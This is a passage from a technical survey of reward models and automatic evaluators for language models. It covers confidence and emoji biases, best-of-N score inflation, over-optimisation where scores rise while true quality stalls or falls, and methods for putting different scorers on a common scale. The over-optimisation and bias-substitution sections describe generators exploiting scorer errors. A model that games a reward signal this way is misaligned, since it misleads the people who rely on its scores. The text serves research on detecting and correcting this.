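The gains are modest, and the Mistral model did not improve on its control. Skywork improved most on chat, from 68.7% to 73.9%. The labels suggest that the scorer had favored Gemma's responses for their emojis, which were 2.4 times as common in preferred responses as in rejected ones before the correction and 0.6 times as common afterwards. A single Δ is a crude fix, since the mismatch ranged from 0.32 on mathematics to 0.89 on factual questions. Fitting a separate Δ for each category raised Skywork's accuracy by another 0.9 points.

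CHARM depends on Arena votes, so it can't correct for a generator without an Arena rating, and many models in AlpacaEval have none. If voters prefer long or heavily formatted answers, the corrected scorer will also give those answers higher scores. Changes in the ratings matter less. With newer ratings, Gemma's expected win rate rose from 42% to about 45%, and Skywork's corrected accuracy was 71.4% instead of 71.5%.

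The target can also lead CHARM to adjust a scorer that already ranks answers correctly. If 58% of voters prefer GPT-4o-mini's answer to Gemma's on every prompt, an accurate scorer would rank GPT-4o-mini first every time. If its score gaps are too large to read as log-odds, CHARM would compute a win rate near 0% for Gemma and wrongly raise Gemma's scores.

Training directly on individual Arena votes worked much worse, lowering Skywork's accuracy to 60.4% and leaving a mismatch of 0.46. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such datasets contain too few battles with the overrated generator, whereas a generator's rating is based on its battles with all its opponents.

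### Confident wording

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang et al., 2025) tested the effect of stated confidence by adding a line such as "Confidence: 9" to RewardBench responses. Given two copies of a response that differed only in this line, the reward model ArmoRM preferred the one with high confidence (7 to 10) to the one with low confidence (0 to 3) in 97% of cases. The figure was still 87% for rejected responses, although the preference might be reasonable for good ones. When the better response had low confidence and the worse one had high confidence, ArmoRM's pairwise accuracy fell from 92% to 41%.

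More natural wording has a similar effect. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before correct answers, the accuracy of their five reward models dropped by 22.6% on average.

Leng and colleagues' main fix trains the reward model on extra pairs. A preferred response should score higher with high confidence, and a rejected response should score higher with low confidence:

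−log σ(r(preferred, high) − r(preferred, low)) − log σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

With this loss, a Llama-based reward model's preference for high confidence on rejected responses fell from 94% to 38%, while its accuracy on unmodified pairs stayed at about 82%. The researchers then used this reward model to train a generator with PPO. On school mathematics, the expected calibration error of the generator's stated confidence was 0.19, compared with 0.26 after training on the same prompts with the old reward model. Accuracy rose from 74% to 77%. But the stated confidence still hardly separated right answers from wrong ones, since a correct answer had higher confidence than an incorrect one in only 55% of comparisons, counting ties as half. The generator had mostly become less confident in all its answers.

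An alternative fix leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence line, scores the rest as r, and adjusts the reward during training:

adjusted reward = r + 2 · (r − running average) · (confidence − 0.5)

Confidence here runs from 0 to 1. If the running average is 1, a response with r = 3 gets a reward of 4.6 at a confidence of 0.9 and 1.4 at 0.1. A response with r = −1 gets −2.6 at 0.9 and 0.6 at 0.1. High confidence raises the reward only for responses that score above the running average. Because that average covers many prompts, the generator gets a higher reward for expressing low confidence on a prompt with a low offset, even when its answer is good.

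### Picking the highest score

Selection inflates scores even if the scorer has no bias at all. Suppose each score is the response's quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The score then has variance 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. On average, the highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 16 responses has an expected score of

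1.77 · 1.41 ≈ 2.50

Quality and noise have the same variance, so on average half of any score is quality. The selected response therefore has an expected quality of 1.25, and the other 1.25 is noise that happened to be positive.

| N | Expected score | Expected quality | Expected quality with a perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
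| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 2.34 |

Suppose another generator writes a single response per prompt, with an average quality of 1.5. Its average score is also 1.5, because the noise in its scores averages out to zero. The best-of-16 system would score a full point higher, although its responses are worse by a quarter of a point. Both systems are scored by the same scorer on the same prompts, but only the best-of-16 scores have gone through selection.

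### When more selection makes responses worse

In the example, quality keeps rising with N, though more slowly than the score, whereas in over-optimisation it levels off or falls while the score keeps rising. In the best-known early measurement, from 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators and optimised against imperfect copies of it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports that the gold score in that study first rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the original generator and then stalled or declined. Lochab and Zhang saw a similar decline when they trained generators against EBRM.

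The square root also appears in the simple selection example. The highest of N normal draws grows roughly with the square root of log N, and the KL divergence of best-of-N is usually put at log N − (N − 1)/N, which grows with log N. Aouad and colleagues add a limit set by the training data. If true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the gain over the original generator is at most

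s · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons used for training, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the original generator can't raise this ceiling.

They tested the dependence on M, the number of training comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and scorers of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each scorer, they found the N, up to 8,192, with the highest gold score. With the smallest scorer, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. Increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6.

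The scorer's largest errors determine whether quality eventually falls as N grows. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves this for scores that are the sum of quality, which stays within fixed limits, and independent noise. With normal noise, quality never falls as N grows. With heavy-tailed noise, where huge errors are rare but much more common than under normal noise, an extreme score is far more likely to come from an extreme error than from high quality. The selected response then ends up no better on average than a random one. It can be worse if the scorer makes its largest errors on bad responses.

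Their tests on real data were fairly reassuring outside programming. They paired 13 reward models with five kinds of task that have checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the four highest-scoring responses were at least as likely to be correct as a random one. The six failures were all on code. One model did best at N = 2 and had lost 5.9 percentage points by N = 32. For three others, any selection made results worse, by 7.6 to 17.1 points. These tests can't rule out a fall beyond N = 32, because at larger N the choice depends on a smaller fraction of top scores. At N = 64, the selected response comes from the top 1% about half the time.

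Ordinary pairwise accuracy and the researchers' own measure of the top scores were about equally good at predicting where limiting N would help. But pairwise accuracy doesn't show which N is safe, and finding that out requires responses whose correctness is known. In the six failing combinations, a limit chosen on one half of such data raised accuracy on the other half by 9.2 points.

### Using a different evaluator

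A second scorer removes the inflation caused by selection if its errors are independent of the first scorer's. In the best-of-16 example, it would give the selected responses an average score of 1.25, which is their true quality. If the two scorers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, half of the inflation remains and the average is about 1.87. Two reward models trained on the same preference data may well share errors, so using a different model does not guarantee independent errors.

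The evaluator must also read the responses that the optimised system writes. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter generator with GRPO against a public reward model, with and without a length penalty. The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but the generator also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, its confidence and accuracy on these questions didn't change. Its multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same in both cases, so a multiple-choice test alone would not have revealed the damage.

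A fixed set of test responses would not have revealed it either. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a correction can produce the same results on such a set whether it succeeds, shifts the scorer's bias to another feature, or goes too far, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every response. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to tell these outcomes apart. They recommend applying best-of-N or further training to at least two generators, then measuring the correctness, length, confidence and flattery of the new responses.

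A scorer used to select a system's responses or train its generator should therefore never be the system's only evaluator. Its scores can show that the optimisation worked as designed, but showing that the responses improved requires an answer key, human readers or a scorer with different errors.

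## Putting different scorers on one scale

Checking a system with a second scorer raises a practical problem, because two scorers rarely use the same units. Suppose a generator writes three responses to one prompt, and two scorers rate them:

| Response | Scorer A | Scorer B | Raw average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 0.40 | 2.70 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 3 | −2.5 | 0.20 | −1.15 |

The raw average picks response 1, but scorer B hardly affects it. Scorer A's scores span 7.5 points and scorer B's only 0.7, so the average mostly repeats scorer A's ranking. (Both scorers give better responses higher numbers. An energy would need its sign flipped first.)

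### Rescaling by the responses at hand

Some transformations need no labels, only the scores themselves. Min-max scaling turns the lowest score into 0 and the highest into 1:

min-max = (s − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

A z-score measures how many standard deviations a score lies above or below the mean:

z = (s − mean) / standard deviation

A response's rank is one more than the number of responses with a higher score. For the table, we apply each method to each scorer's scores separately and then average the two results. The last two columns repeat the calculation without response 3.

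| Method | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 1, without 3 | Response 2, without 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 2.70 | 2.20 | −1.15 | 2.70 | 2.20 |
| Min-max | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Z-score | 0.24 | 0.74 | −0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| Rank (lower is better) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Min-max scaling and z-scores pick response 2, and ranks give a tie. Ranks keep only the order, so they don't reflect how far ahead scorer B puts response 2. The other two methods discard the unit and the zero point, but they keep both the order and the relative sizes of the gaps between each scorer's scores. For example, scorer A's gap between responses 1 and 2 is a quarter of its gap between responses 2 and 3, both before and after rescaling.

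Without response 3, the z-scores tie too. Two responses always get z-scores of 0.71 and −0.71, whether the gap between them is 0.01 or 10, so when two scorers disagree, their z-scores average to zero for both responses. Changing response 3's scores can even reverse the result. If they were 3.0 and 0.0 instead of −2.5 and 0.20, the average z-scores would be 0.52 for response 1 and 0.36 for response 2. Both scorers would still put response 3 last, but response 1 would win because the gap between responses 1 and 2 would be wider in scorer A's z-scores and narrower in scorer B's.

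In *Preliminary WMT24 Ranking of General MT Systems and LLMs* (2024), Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues used min-max scaling to rank the entries in WMT, an annual machine translation competition, before the human ratings were ready. They scored each system with two metrics, MetricX and CometKiwi, and averaged each metric's scores over the test set. They then scaled each metric's averages so that the best system got 1 and the worst got N, the number of systems, and averaged the two scaled scores for each system.

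For Czech to Ukrainian, a very weak system, CycleL, came last at 21.0, and seventeen of the twenty listed systems were squeezed between 1.0 and 3.0. Removing CycleL would spread them out, but it would also change the relative weight of the metrics. MetricX's range would shrink by a factor of 2.8 and CometKiwi's by only 1.4, so MetricX would count about twice as much relative to CometKiwi as before. On the published scores, which are rounded, GPT-4 is narrowly ahead of Gemini 1.5 Pro with CycleL included and narrowly behind without it.

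The organisers changed the method a year later because min-max scaling is so sensitive to outliers. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) combine up to five metrics, two of them language-model judges, with a more robust relative of the z-score:

(x − median) / (highest − 25th percentile)

Here x is a system's average score on one metric, and the median and percentile are taken over all systems for that language pair. Making the worst system worse no longer changes the scale. But the result still depends on which systems take part, since adding a few strong ones would move both the median and the percentile.

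### Z-scores over a data set or within a prompt

A developer can avoid this dependence on the other candidates by computing each scorer's mean and standard deviation once, over a large fixed set of prompts and responses. Suppose scorer A has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 3.0 on that set, and scorer B has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The average z-scores are then 0.42 for response 1 and 1.42 for response 2, whether or not response 3 is included. This method divides all of a scorer's gaps between responses by the same number, so a large gap on one prompt still counts for more than a small gap on another.

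However, the per-prompt offsets stay in the scores and inflate the standard deviation. In the six reward models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured, differences between prompts made up 34% to 64% of the variance. After rescaling to an overall standard deviation of 1, the typical spread within a prompt would be 0.81 for the model at 34% and 0.60 for the model at 64%. The second model would have less influence on every choice between responses, only because its offsets vary more.

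Z-scores within a prompt remove the offsets. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, use them to choose one response from a fixed set of K candidates when several reward models may disagree. Each reward model scores each candidate n times, for example in n slightly reworded versions. For each prompt and each reward model m, they compute

z = (R − mean of all K · n scores from m) / (standard deviation of all K · n scores from m)

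DARC then combines the reward models with a soft minimum, which gives more weight to whichever model rates a candidate lowest. Without the rescaling, a model with an unusually low offset would dominate this step.

Pooling the reworded versions has a side effect that the paper doesn't discuss. If rewording changes a model's scores a lot, the standard deviation grows and the gaps between candidates shrink. Suppose two models' average scores for the candidates each have a standard deviation of 1. If rewording adds no variation to the first model's scores but adds variation with a standard deviation of 2 to the second's, the second model's gaps shrink to 45% of the first's. This is a sensible penalty for erratic scores, but it doesn't affect a model that reliably rewards long answers.

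Within-prompt z-scores remove the difference between prompts where the choice of response matters and prompts where it doesn't. Four nearly identical responses get the same spread as one correct answer and three wrong ones, so the rescaling can turn tiny random differences into large z-scores. The problem is worst when an evaluator compares two generators with one response each per prompt. Every prompt then contributes 0.71 to one generator and −0.71 to the other, so the system-level difference depends only on how many prompts each generator wins. A generator that wins two prompts narrowly and loses the third badly comes out ahead.

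Zou and colleagues use the z-scores only to choose responses. In a test with three public reward models, they report how much each model's own score improved over ordinary best-of-N, since the models' absolute scores aren't comparable. One version of DARC improved on 296 of 500 prompts, tied on 168 and did worse on 36. However, these counts are based on improvements aggregated across the three models, which combines different units because subtracting a baseline removes a model's offset but not its unit. The models that scored the responses had also helped to choose them.

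### Percentiles against a reference generator

Instead of comparing a response with whatever other candidates happen to be present, a developer can compare it with many responses from one fixed generator. The percentile of a response is

share of reference responses that score lower + ½ · share that score the same

Suppose the reference generator writes 100 responses to the prompt in the example. Scorer A ranks response 1 above 90 of them and response 2 above 80, while scorer B ranks response 1 above 45 and response 2 above 95. The average fractions are 0.68 for response 1 and 0.88 for response 2, so response 2 wins. Dropping response 3 doesn't change these averages, because the reference responses are a separate set.

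In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) use this transformation in reinforcement learning, with 100 responses per prompt from the original generator. The result, which they call a calibrated reward, is a response's rank among those 100, not the probability that it is correct. They prove that the transformation never reverses the order of two responses to the same prompt, and that applying any strictly increasing function, such as the exponential, to the raw scores does not change the result.

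They also prove that the reference generator's own percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt, if no two responses have the same score. The distribution of raw scores, however, varies between prompts. When Balashankar and colleagues plotted the raw scores of 100 responses against their ranks for each of ten prompts, the curves had clearly different shapes. A one-point increase can therefore move a response past many reference responses on one prompt and few on another.

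The even spread also solves a problem from the derivation of DPO, where nobody could compute the constant Z(x). *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025), which uses the same percentile as a reward, has "exact partition functions" in its subtitle, and the reason takes one line. Averaging exp(u/β) over values of u spread evenly from 0 to 1 gives

Z = β · (e^(1/β) − 1)

This is about 2,200 when β is 0.1, and it is the same for every prompt, every scorer and every reference generator.

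The average percentile of a new generator's responses is the share of comparisons with the reference generator that the new one wins, according to the scorer. Averages from two scorers are therefore win rates against the same generator, which makes them easier to compare than average rewards.

A percentile doesn't measure how far a response is above the best reference response. If a new generator beats all 100 reference responses on every prompt, all its responses get 1.0, and further improvement can't raise its scores. A high percentile also doesn't guarantee a good response, because a wrong answer can be in the top tenth when the reference generator almost always fails.

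The percentile is also only an estimate. Balashankar and colleagues show that with probability at least 1 − δ, no response's estimate for a given prompt is off by more than

√(log(2/δ) / (2K))

With K = 100 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.14. Reducing it to 0.05 would take 738 reference responses per prompt.

In one set of experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness, training on percentiles gave a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence than the alternatives did. On summarisation, the trade-off was about the same. A larger reward model determined which responses won. These results support using percentiles as a training signal, but the experiments didn't test whether percentiles from two scorers agree.

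### Log-sigmoid transforms

Ranks and percentiles ignore the fact that a Bradley-Terry reward gap has a unit, the log-odds of a preference. The log-sigmoid transform uses that unit:

u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x))

Here r_ref(x) is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, u is the logarithm of the probability that people prefer y to the reference response. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) introduced this transformation for training generators on several rewards at once.

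The reference score has to be subtracted before log σ is applied, because log σ is nonlinear. Scores of 0 and 1 become −0.69 and −0.31, which are 0.38 apart. If the prompt's offset were 5 higher, the scores would be 5 and 6, and the transformed values would be only 0.004 apart. Subtracting the reference score first cancels the offset, since both scores include it.

The transform preserves the order of responses to a prompt. It barely changes the reward gaps between responses far below the reference, but nearly erases the gaps between responses far above it. Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. Their raw rewards differ by 2.3, so with a KL penalty weight of 1, RLHF would multiply the better response's probability relative to the other by 10. With the transformed reward, the factor is 1.01. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues argue that a reader would hardly notice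 such a difference, and that a reward model probably can't measure it reliably.

Adding the transformed scores from several scorers is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. If the judgments are independent given the prompt and response, the sum is the log-probability that the response beats the reference on every quality. In the paper's example, one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two qualities, and another has a 45% chance on one and 99% on the other. Their raw rewards have the same sum, but the products of their probabilities are 0.81 and 0.45, so the transformed sum favours the response that does well on both qualities.

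The researchers trained a small PaLM 2 generator with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. The harmlessness reference was a stock refusal. The helpfulness reference was the 85th percentile score among 64 responses to the same prompt. At every strength of the KL penalty, the transformed sum improved the two qualities together more than the raw sum did, according to an evaluator that they hadn't used in training.

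The transform puts two scorers on one scale only if both already measure log-odds, which you can't tell from the scores alone. Suppose the reference response in the running example gets 3.0 from scorer A and 0.5 from scorer B. If we treat both scorers' outputs as log-odds, response 1 has probabilities of 0.88 and 0.48 of beating the reference (product 0.42), and response 2 has 0.62 and 0.60 (product 0.37), so response 1 wins. But if scorer B's 0.40 and 0.90 are already probabilities of beating the reference, the products are 0.35 and 0.56, and response 2 wins.

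### Equal spread is not equal reliability

Rescaling to equal spread gives every scorer the same influence, even those whose scores are unrelated to quality. Suppose scorer A's scores have a correlation of 0.9 with quality and scorer B's are random. After both are converted to z-scores, their average has a correlation of 0.9/√2, or 0.64, with quality, so using scorer A alone would be much better. In the running example, scorer B would have done less harm to an average of the raw scores, but only because its range happened to be narrow.

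*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared the scores of two small language-model judges with human ratings of the same responses. The judge based on Llama 3 scored 23.0 points above the human ratings on average, and the one based on Qwen2.5 scored 9.5 points above. Z-scores would remove both errors but would not change the judges' correlations with the human ratings, which were only 0.275 for Llama and 0.340 for Qwen. The two judges' correlation with each other was 0.531, so averaging their z-scores would give a correlation of about 0.35 with the human ratings, barely better than the Qwen judge alone.

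When scorers share errors, averaging them with equal weights also counts those errors more than once. In the 2025 WMT ranking from English to Egyptian Arabic, the judge based on GPT-4.1 gave Gemini 2.5 Pro its highest score, 9.5 points above Shy-hunyuan-MT. Three trained metrics all scored Shy-hunyuan-MT higher than Gemini, and it finished first while Gemini finished eighth. Those metrics supplied three of the five equally weighted scores. The organisers warn that trained metrics often correlate highly with one another and that some entrants had optimised their systems for them. *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* (Dranch, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 had the most wins across all languages in the later human evaluation. That total doesn't establish which system was better in Egyptian Arabic, but it shows why the organisers let the human results replace the automatic ones.

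A scorer's reliability also depends on how it is measured. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) compares translation metrics by several measures of how well they match human ratings. For Japanese-to-English translation, a version of MetricX ranked 25th by one measure and 6th by two others.

### Matching score gaps by agreement with people

Labels can show what a score gap means on each scorer. In *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) asked how large a system-level difference must be on each translation metric before people usually agree about which system is better. They used ToShip23, a private Microsoft dataset with human ratings for 6,530 pairs of translation systems in 94 languages.

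For each metric, they sorted the system pairs by the size of the metric's system-level difference. At each size, they took the 300 pairs with the closest differences and counted how often the metric and the human ratings favoured the same system. A difference of 1 BLEU point, for example, drew on pairs that differed by roughly 0.9 to 1.1 points. Large differences are rarer, so those bins had to be wider. They then fitted a smooth curve to the results:

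agreement = φ₁ / (1 + exp(−φ₂ · difference))

Here φ₂ sets how quickly agreement rises, and φ₁ is the ceiling it approaches. The ceiling lets the curve represent a metric that stays unreliable however large the score difference is, which no linear rescaling can do. The table shows the score differences needed for three levels of agreement. ChrF resembles BLEU but compares characters instead of words, and the other metrics are trained models.

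| Metric | 65% agreement | 80% agreement | 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 1.06 | 2.34 | never |
| ChrF | 0.76 | 1.63 | 3.05 |
| BLEURT-20 | 0.49 | 1.07 | 1.73 |
| COMET-22 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.56 | 1.24 | 1.99 |

A gain of 1.06 BLEU points and a gain of 0.24 CometKiwi points justify about the same confidence that people would prefer the new system. xCOMET requires more than twice CometKiwi's difference for the same agreement, but this is mostly because the two metrics use different units, since they are almost equally accurate over the whole dataset (81.4% and 81.5%). Units don't explain most of BLEU's difference from them, because its overall accuracy is only 70.3% and its curve never reaches 90% agreement.

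The thresholds are less precise than their two decimal places suggest. With 300 pairs and 65% agreement, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points. The researchers also chose the shape of the curve by eye, and it gives implausibly low agreement for score differences near zero. BLEU's published thresholds imply a ceiling of about 88%, and the formula gives half the ceiling at a difference of zero, or 44%, which is below the 50% expected by chance.

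Agreement measures how often the metric identifies the better system, not how much better that system is. It also differs from statistical significance. When Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues enlarged a test set by resampling, the difference between two systems stayed roughly constant, but the p-value kept falling. With enough sentences, even a difference too small for people to notice becomes significant. They recommend reporting statistical significance alongside agreement, since a small test set can produce a large difference by chance.

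### Where the fitted curves fail

To check whether the curves hold elsewhere, the researchers applied them to 1,414 system pairs from WMT 2022 and 2023, which had different texts and rating methods. They converted each score difference into a predicted agreement, then measured the actual agreement on the 300 pairs nearest each predicted level. Most metrics followed the general trend. COMET-22 agreed with people more often than its curve predicted. A 2021 version of COMET that works without a reference translation agreed much less often than predicted, and it fell short at every level. Its overall accuracy was 69.5% on the 2023 pairs, compared with 76.8% on ToShip23.

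The kind of comparison matters even more for BLEU. Some pairs in ToShip23 consist of a system and an improved version from the same team, and others consist of unrelated systems. A gain of 2 BLEU points matched the human ranking about 90% of the time for related systems and about 55% of the time for unrelated ones. The pooled curve gives 77%, which is too low for related systems and too high for unrelated ones. BLEU also reaches 90% on related systems but not on the pooled data. CometKiwi's results were similar for both kinds of pair.

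A metric's curve can also depend on the language pair. ChrF's curve was different for pairs involving Chinese, Japanese or Korean, while CometKiwi's was about the same. Almost none of the systems in ToShip23 were large language models, so the thresholds may not suit current translation systems.

In principle, the method also works for reward models. Peng and colleagues did something similar for pairs of responses when they fitted WildReward's score gaps to the chance of a correct ordering. Applying it to pairs of generators takes far more data than it seems to, because the pairs overlap. Forty generators with human votes form 780 pairs, but each generator appears in 39 of them. If a scorer overrates one generator, as Skywork did with Gemma, that error affects all 39 pairs. ToShip23 had more systems than pairs, so its pairs were much closer to independent.

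### Anchors, fitted maps and refitting

A workable procedure for putting reward models on a common scale starts by specifying the outcome that the scale will predict. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that people and LLM judges often rank quality measures in the same order but give them different absolute scores, and recommends adjusting the judges' scores to a human baseline. That baseline has to measure the same outcome for every scorer.

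Different scorers can be put on one scale by mapping their scores to the probability that a reader prefers a response to an anchor, which is a response to the same prompt from a fixed reference generator. Every scorer scores the same anchors. Subtracting the anchor's score removes the prompt's offset, so a new prompt needs its own anchor but no new labels. The labels for fitting the map come from people who compare a varied set of responses with their anchors. This set should include bad responses as well as good ones, because a map fitted only to good responses has to extrapolate to low scores.

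Platt scaling or isotonic regression then gives each scorer its own map from the gap to a probability. In the simplest version,

probability = σ(a · (response's score − anchor's score))

where the labels determine a for each scorer. In the running example, let the anchor's scores be 3.0 from scorer A and 0.5 from scorer B, and let a be 0.3 for scorer A. The table shows two possible results for scorer B.

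| Response | Scorer A | Scorer B, a = 4 | Average | Scorer B, a = 0.4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 40% | 52% | 49% | 57% |
| 2 | 54% | 83% | 68% | 54% | 54% |
| 3 | 16% | 23% | 20% | 47% | 32% |

If scorer B's gaps predict readers' choices well, the fitted curve is steep and response 2 wins. If they predict little, the curve is flat, all of scorer B's probabilities stay near 50%, and response 1 wins. Z-scores would treat both cases the same. A plain average is still a crude way to combine the probabilities, and weighting the scorers by accuracy is a separate decision.

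The maps need to be checked on labelled data that wasn't used to fit them. Holding out random responses is too easy a test, because the same prompts and generators appear in both the fitting data and the test data. Holding out whole prompts and whole generators comes closer to the WMT test that revealed the failings of the 2021 COMET model. The predicted probabilities should match the observed frequencies for each scorer and each generator separately. With 100 held-out responses at a predicted probability near 70%, the standard error of the observed frequency is 4.6 percentage points, so a small set of labels can reveal only large mismatches.

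The developer needs to refit the map whenever the scorer changes, including when it has a new checkpoint or, for a judge, a new prompt. The old labels still work, because readers' preferences between the labelled responses and their anchors haven't changed, so the developer only has to run the new scorer on those texts before refitting.

A change of generator is harder to notice and takes more work to fix. Rescoring the old responses gives the same scores, so it can't show whether the new generator's responses have features that the scorer overrates. The developer needs new, labeled responses from that generator. A hundred labeled responses may be enough for a useful correction, as they were when Agnihotri and Kapoor refitted their scorer for code. A change of reference generator also requires new comparisons, because a 70% chance of beating a weak reference generator indicates lower quality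 than the same chance of beating a strong one.

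## Combining scorers with different kinds of output

Fitting a separate probability map for each scorer takes labels, and a developer who combines dozens of scorers may have very few. The scorers may also return quite different things:

| Output | Example | Main problem in a combination |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | −3.2 | No fixed unit or zero point |
| Success probability | 0.7 | Holds for one generator only |
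| Energy | 14.1 | Lower is better, and the offset is unknown |
| Verdict | yes | Many responses tie |
| Log-probability of "yes" | −0.4 | Depends on how the model words its verdict |
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 7 | Few levels, which judges use differently |
| Ranking | B, D, A, C | Depends on the other candidates |

It is easy to turn all of these into numbers, but each conversion discards something.

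### One model, four conversions

*RMGAP* tests whether scorers adapt to what a user asks for. Each item has four responses in different styles, and each response comes with a prompt that it suits best. *RMGAP* used one chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as a scorer in four ways. The last column shows how often the right response scored above the other three.

| Conversion | Pairwise accuracy | Best of four |
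|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of "YES" | 66.8% | 43.8% |
| Weighted log-probability of the response | 61.3% | 37.2% |
| Ranking | 58.2% | 36.8% |
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 43.8% | 20.0% |
| Guessing | 50% | 25% |

The ratings do worse than guessing, probably because of ties. RMGAP counts a pair as correct only if the right response scores strictly higher, so a tie is an error. A judge that gives tied scores to a third of the pairs and orders two thirds of the rest correctly would get about 44%.

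A judge's reply can also lack a readable rating. If RMGAP can't find a number in the reply after three attempts, it assigns a 5. When a judge rates most responses 7 or 8, this default puts a response last just because its rating couldn't be read. It would be safer to record the rating as missing and rely on the other scorers.

For the ranking, the model reads all four responses together, and the benchmark gives them 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. The average is therefore always 2.5, however good or bad the responses are. A response that gets 3 points would get 4 if the best candidate were replaced by a bad one. The rankings were also unstable. When RMGAP worded a prompt in three equivalent ways, the model gave the same ranking for all three only 1.6% of the time, compared with 34.6% for the log-probability of "YES". A much larger model, with 235 billion parameters, reached 69.8% pairwise accuracy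 with rankings but repeated its ranking only 16.3% of the time.

Ranking responses by the log-probability of "YES" separates those that would all get a plain "yes". The idea comes from *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024), which trained models specifically to give such verdicts. But the ranking ignores the probability of "NO". Suppose the model gives one response a 30% chance of "YES" and a 10% chance of "NO", with the rest on other openings such as "The", and gives a second response 40% and 60%. The second ranks higher, although "YES" is three times as likely as "NO" for the first.

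The remaining conversion sums the log-probabilities of the response's tokens, weighting each token 0.93 times as much as the one before. The first 50 tokens carry 97% of the weight. The responses average 400 to 1,500 tokens, depending on the subject, so most of the text hardly affects the score.

### Weaver: from scores to votes

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan et al., 2025) describes Weaver, a method that converts each scorer's output to a yes or no vote on whether a response is correct. It then combines the votes using weak supervision, a family of statistical methods for merging many unreliable sources when few correct labels are available.

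The first step puts each scorer's outputs on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper describes this both as min-max scaling and as a version that maps the 5th percentile to 0 and the 95th to 1, which is less sensitive to outliers.

Next, a threshold turns each number into a vote. The researchers compared a fixed threshold of 0.5, a threshold that makes the share of yes votes equal the share of correct responses, and a rule that gives a yes only to the top 15% of scores. Weaver sets its thresholds with a small labelled set. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, it averaged 79.0% on four benchmarks. With thresholds from labels for 5% of the questions, it averaged 87.5%, and more labels didn't help. (For 1% of the questions, one table gives 84.5% and another 87.5%.)

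Converting scores to votes discards the size of the differences between them. In a separate test, logistic regression trained on labelled data was 2.9 to 6.4 points more accurate with the original scores than with votes. A threshold also brings back the problem of offsets. If a pairwise reward model gives high scores to all responses to a question, they all get a yes vote, and its votes don't help to choose among them.

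Weaver then drops scorers that give nearly every response the same vote. If between 20% and 80% of responses are correct, it drops any scorer that votes yes less than 20% or more than 80% of the time. If fewer than 20% are correct, it drops scorers that vote yes more than 80% of the time, and if more than 80% are correct, it drops those that vote yes less than 20% of the time. Dropping these scorers raised average accuracy from 79.4% to 85.2%. Nearly all of that gain came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where accuracy rose from 52.0% to 72.7%.

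### Estimating accuracy from agreement

A scorer's accuracy would be easy to measure with labels. Weaver infers it mostly from how often the scorers agree. Let π be the share of responses that are correct, which the small labelled set provides. Let tᵢ be the probability that scorer i votes yes on a correct response, and fᵢ the probability that it votes yes on an incorrect one. Its overall share of yes votes is

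P(i yes) = π · tᵢ + (1 − π) · fᵢ

The method assumes conditional independence, which means that once we know whether a response is correct, one scorer's vote tells us nothing more about another's. Two scorers then both vote yes with probability

P(i and j yes) = π · tᵢ · tⱼ + (1 − π) · fᵢ · fⱼ

Counting the left sides requires no labels. Weaver writes such equations for every scorer and every pair, then uses gradient descent to find the rates that minimize the squared mismatch. With 33 scorers, there are 66 unknown rates and 528 pairs.

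Three scorers are few enough to solve by hand. Subtracting the product P(i yes) · P(j yes) from the second equation leaves the agreement beyond chance:

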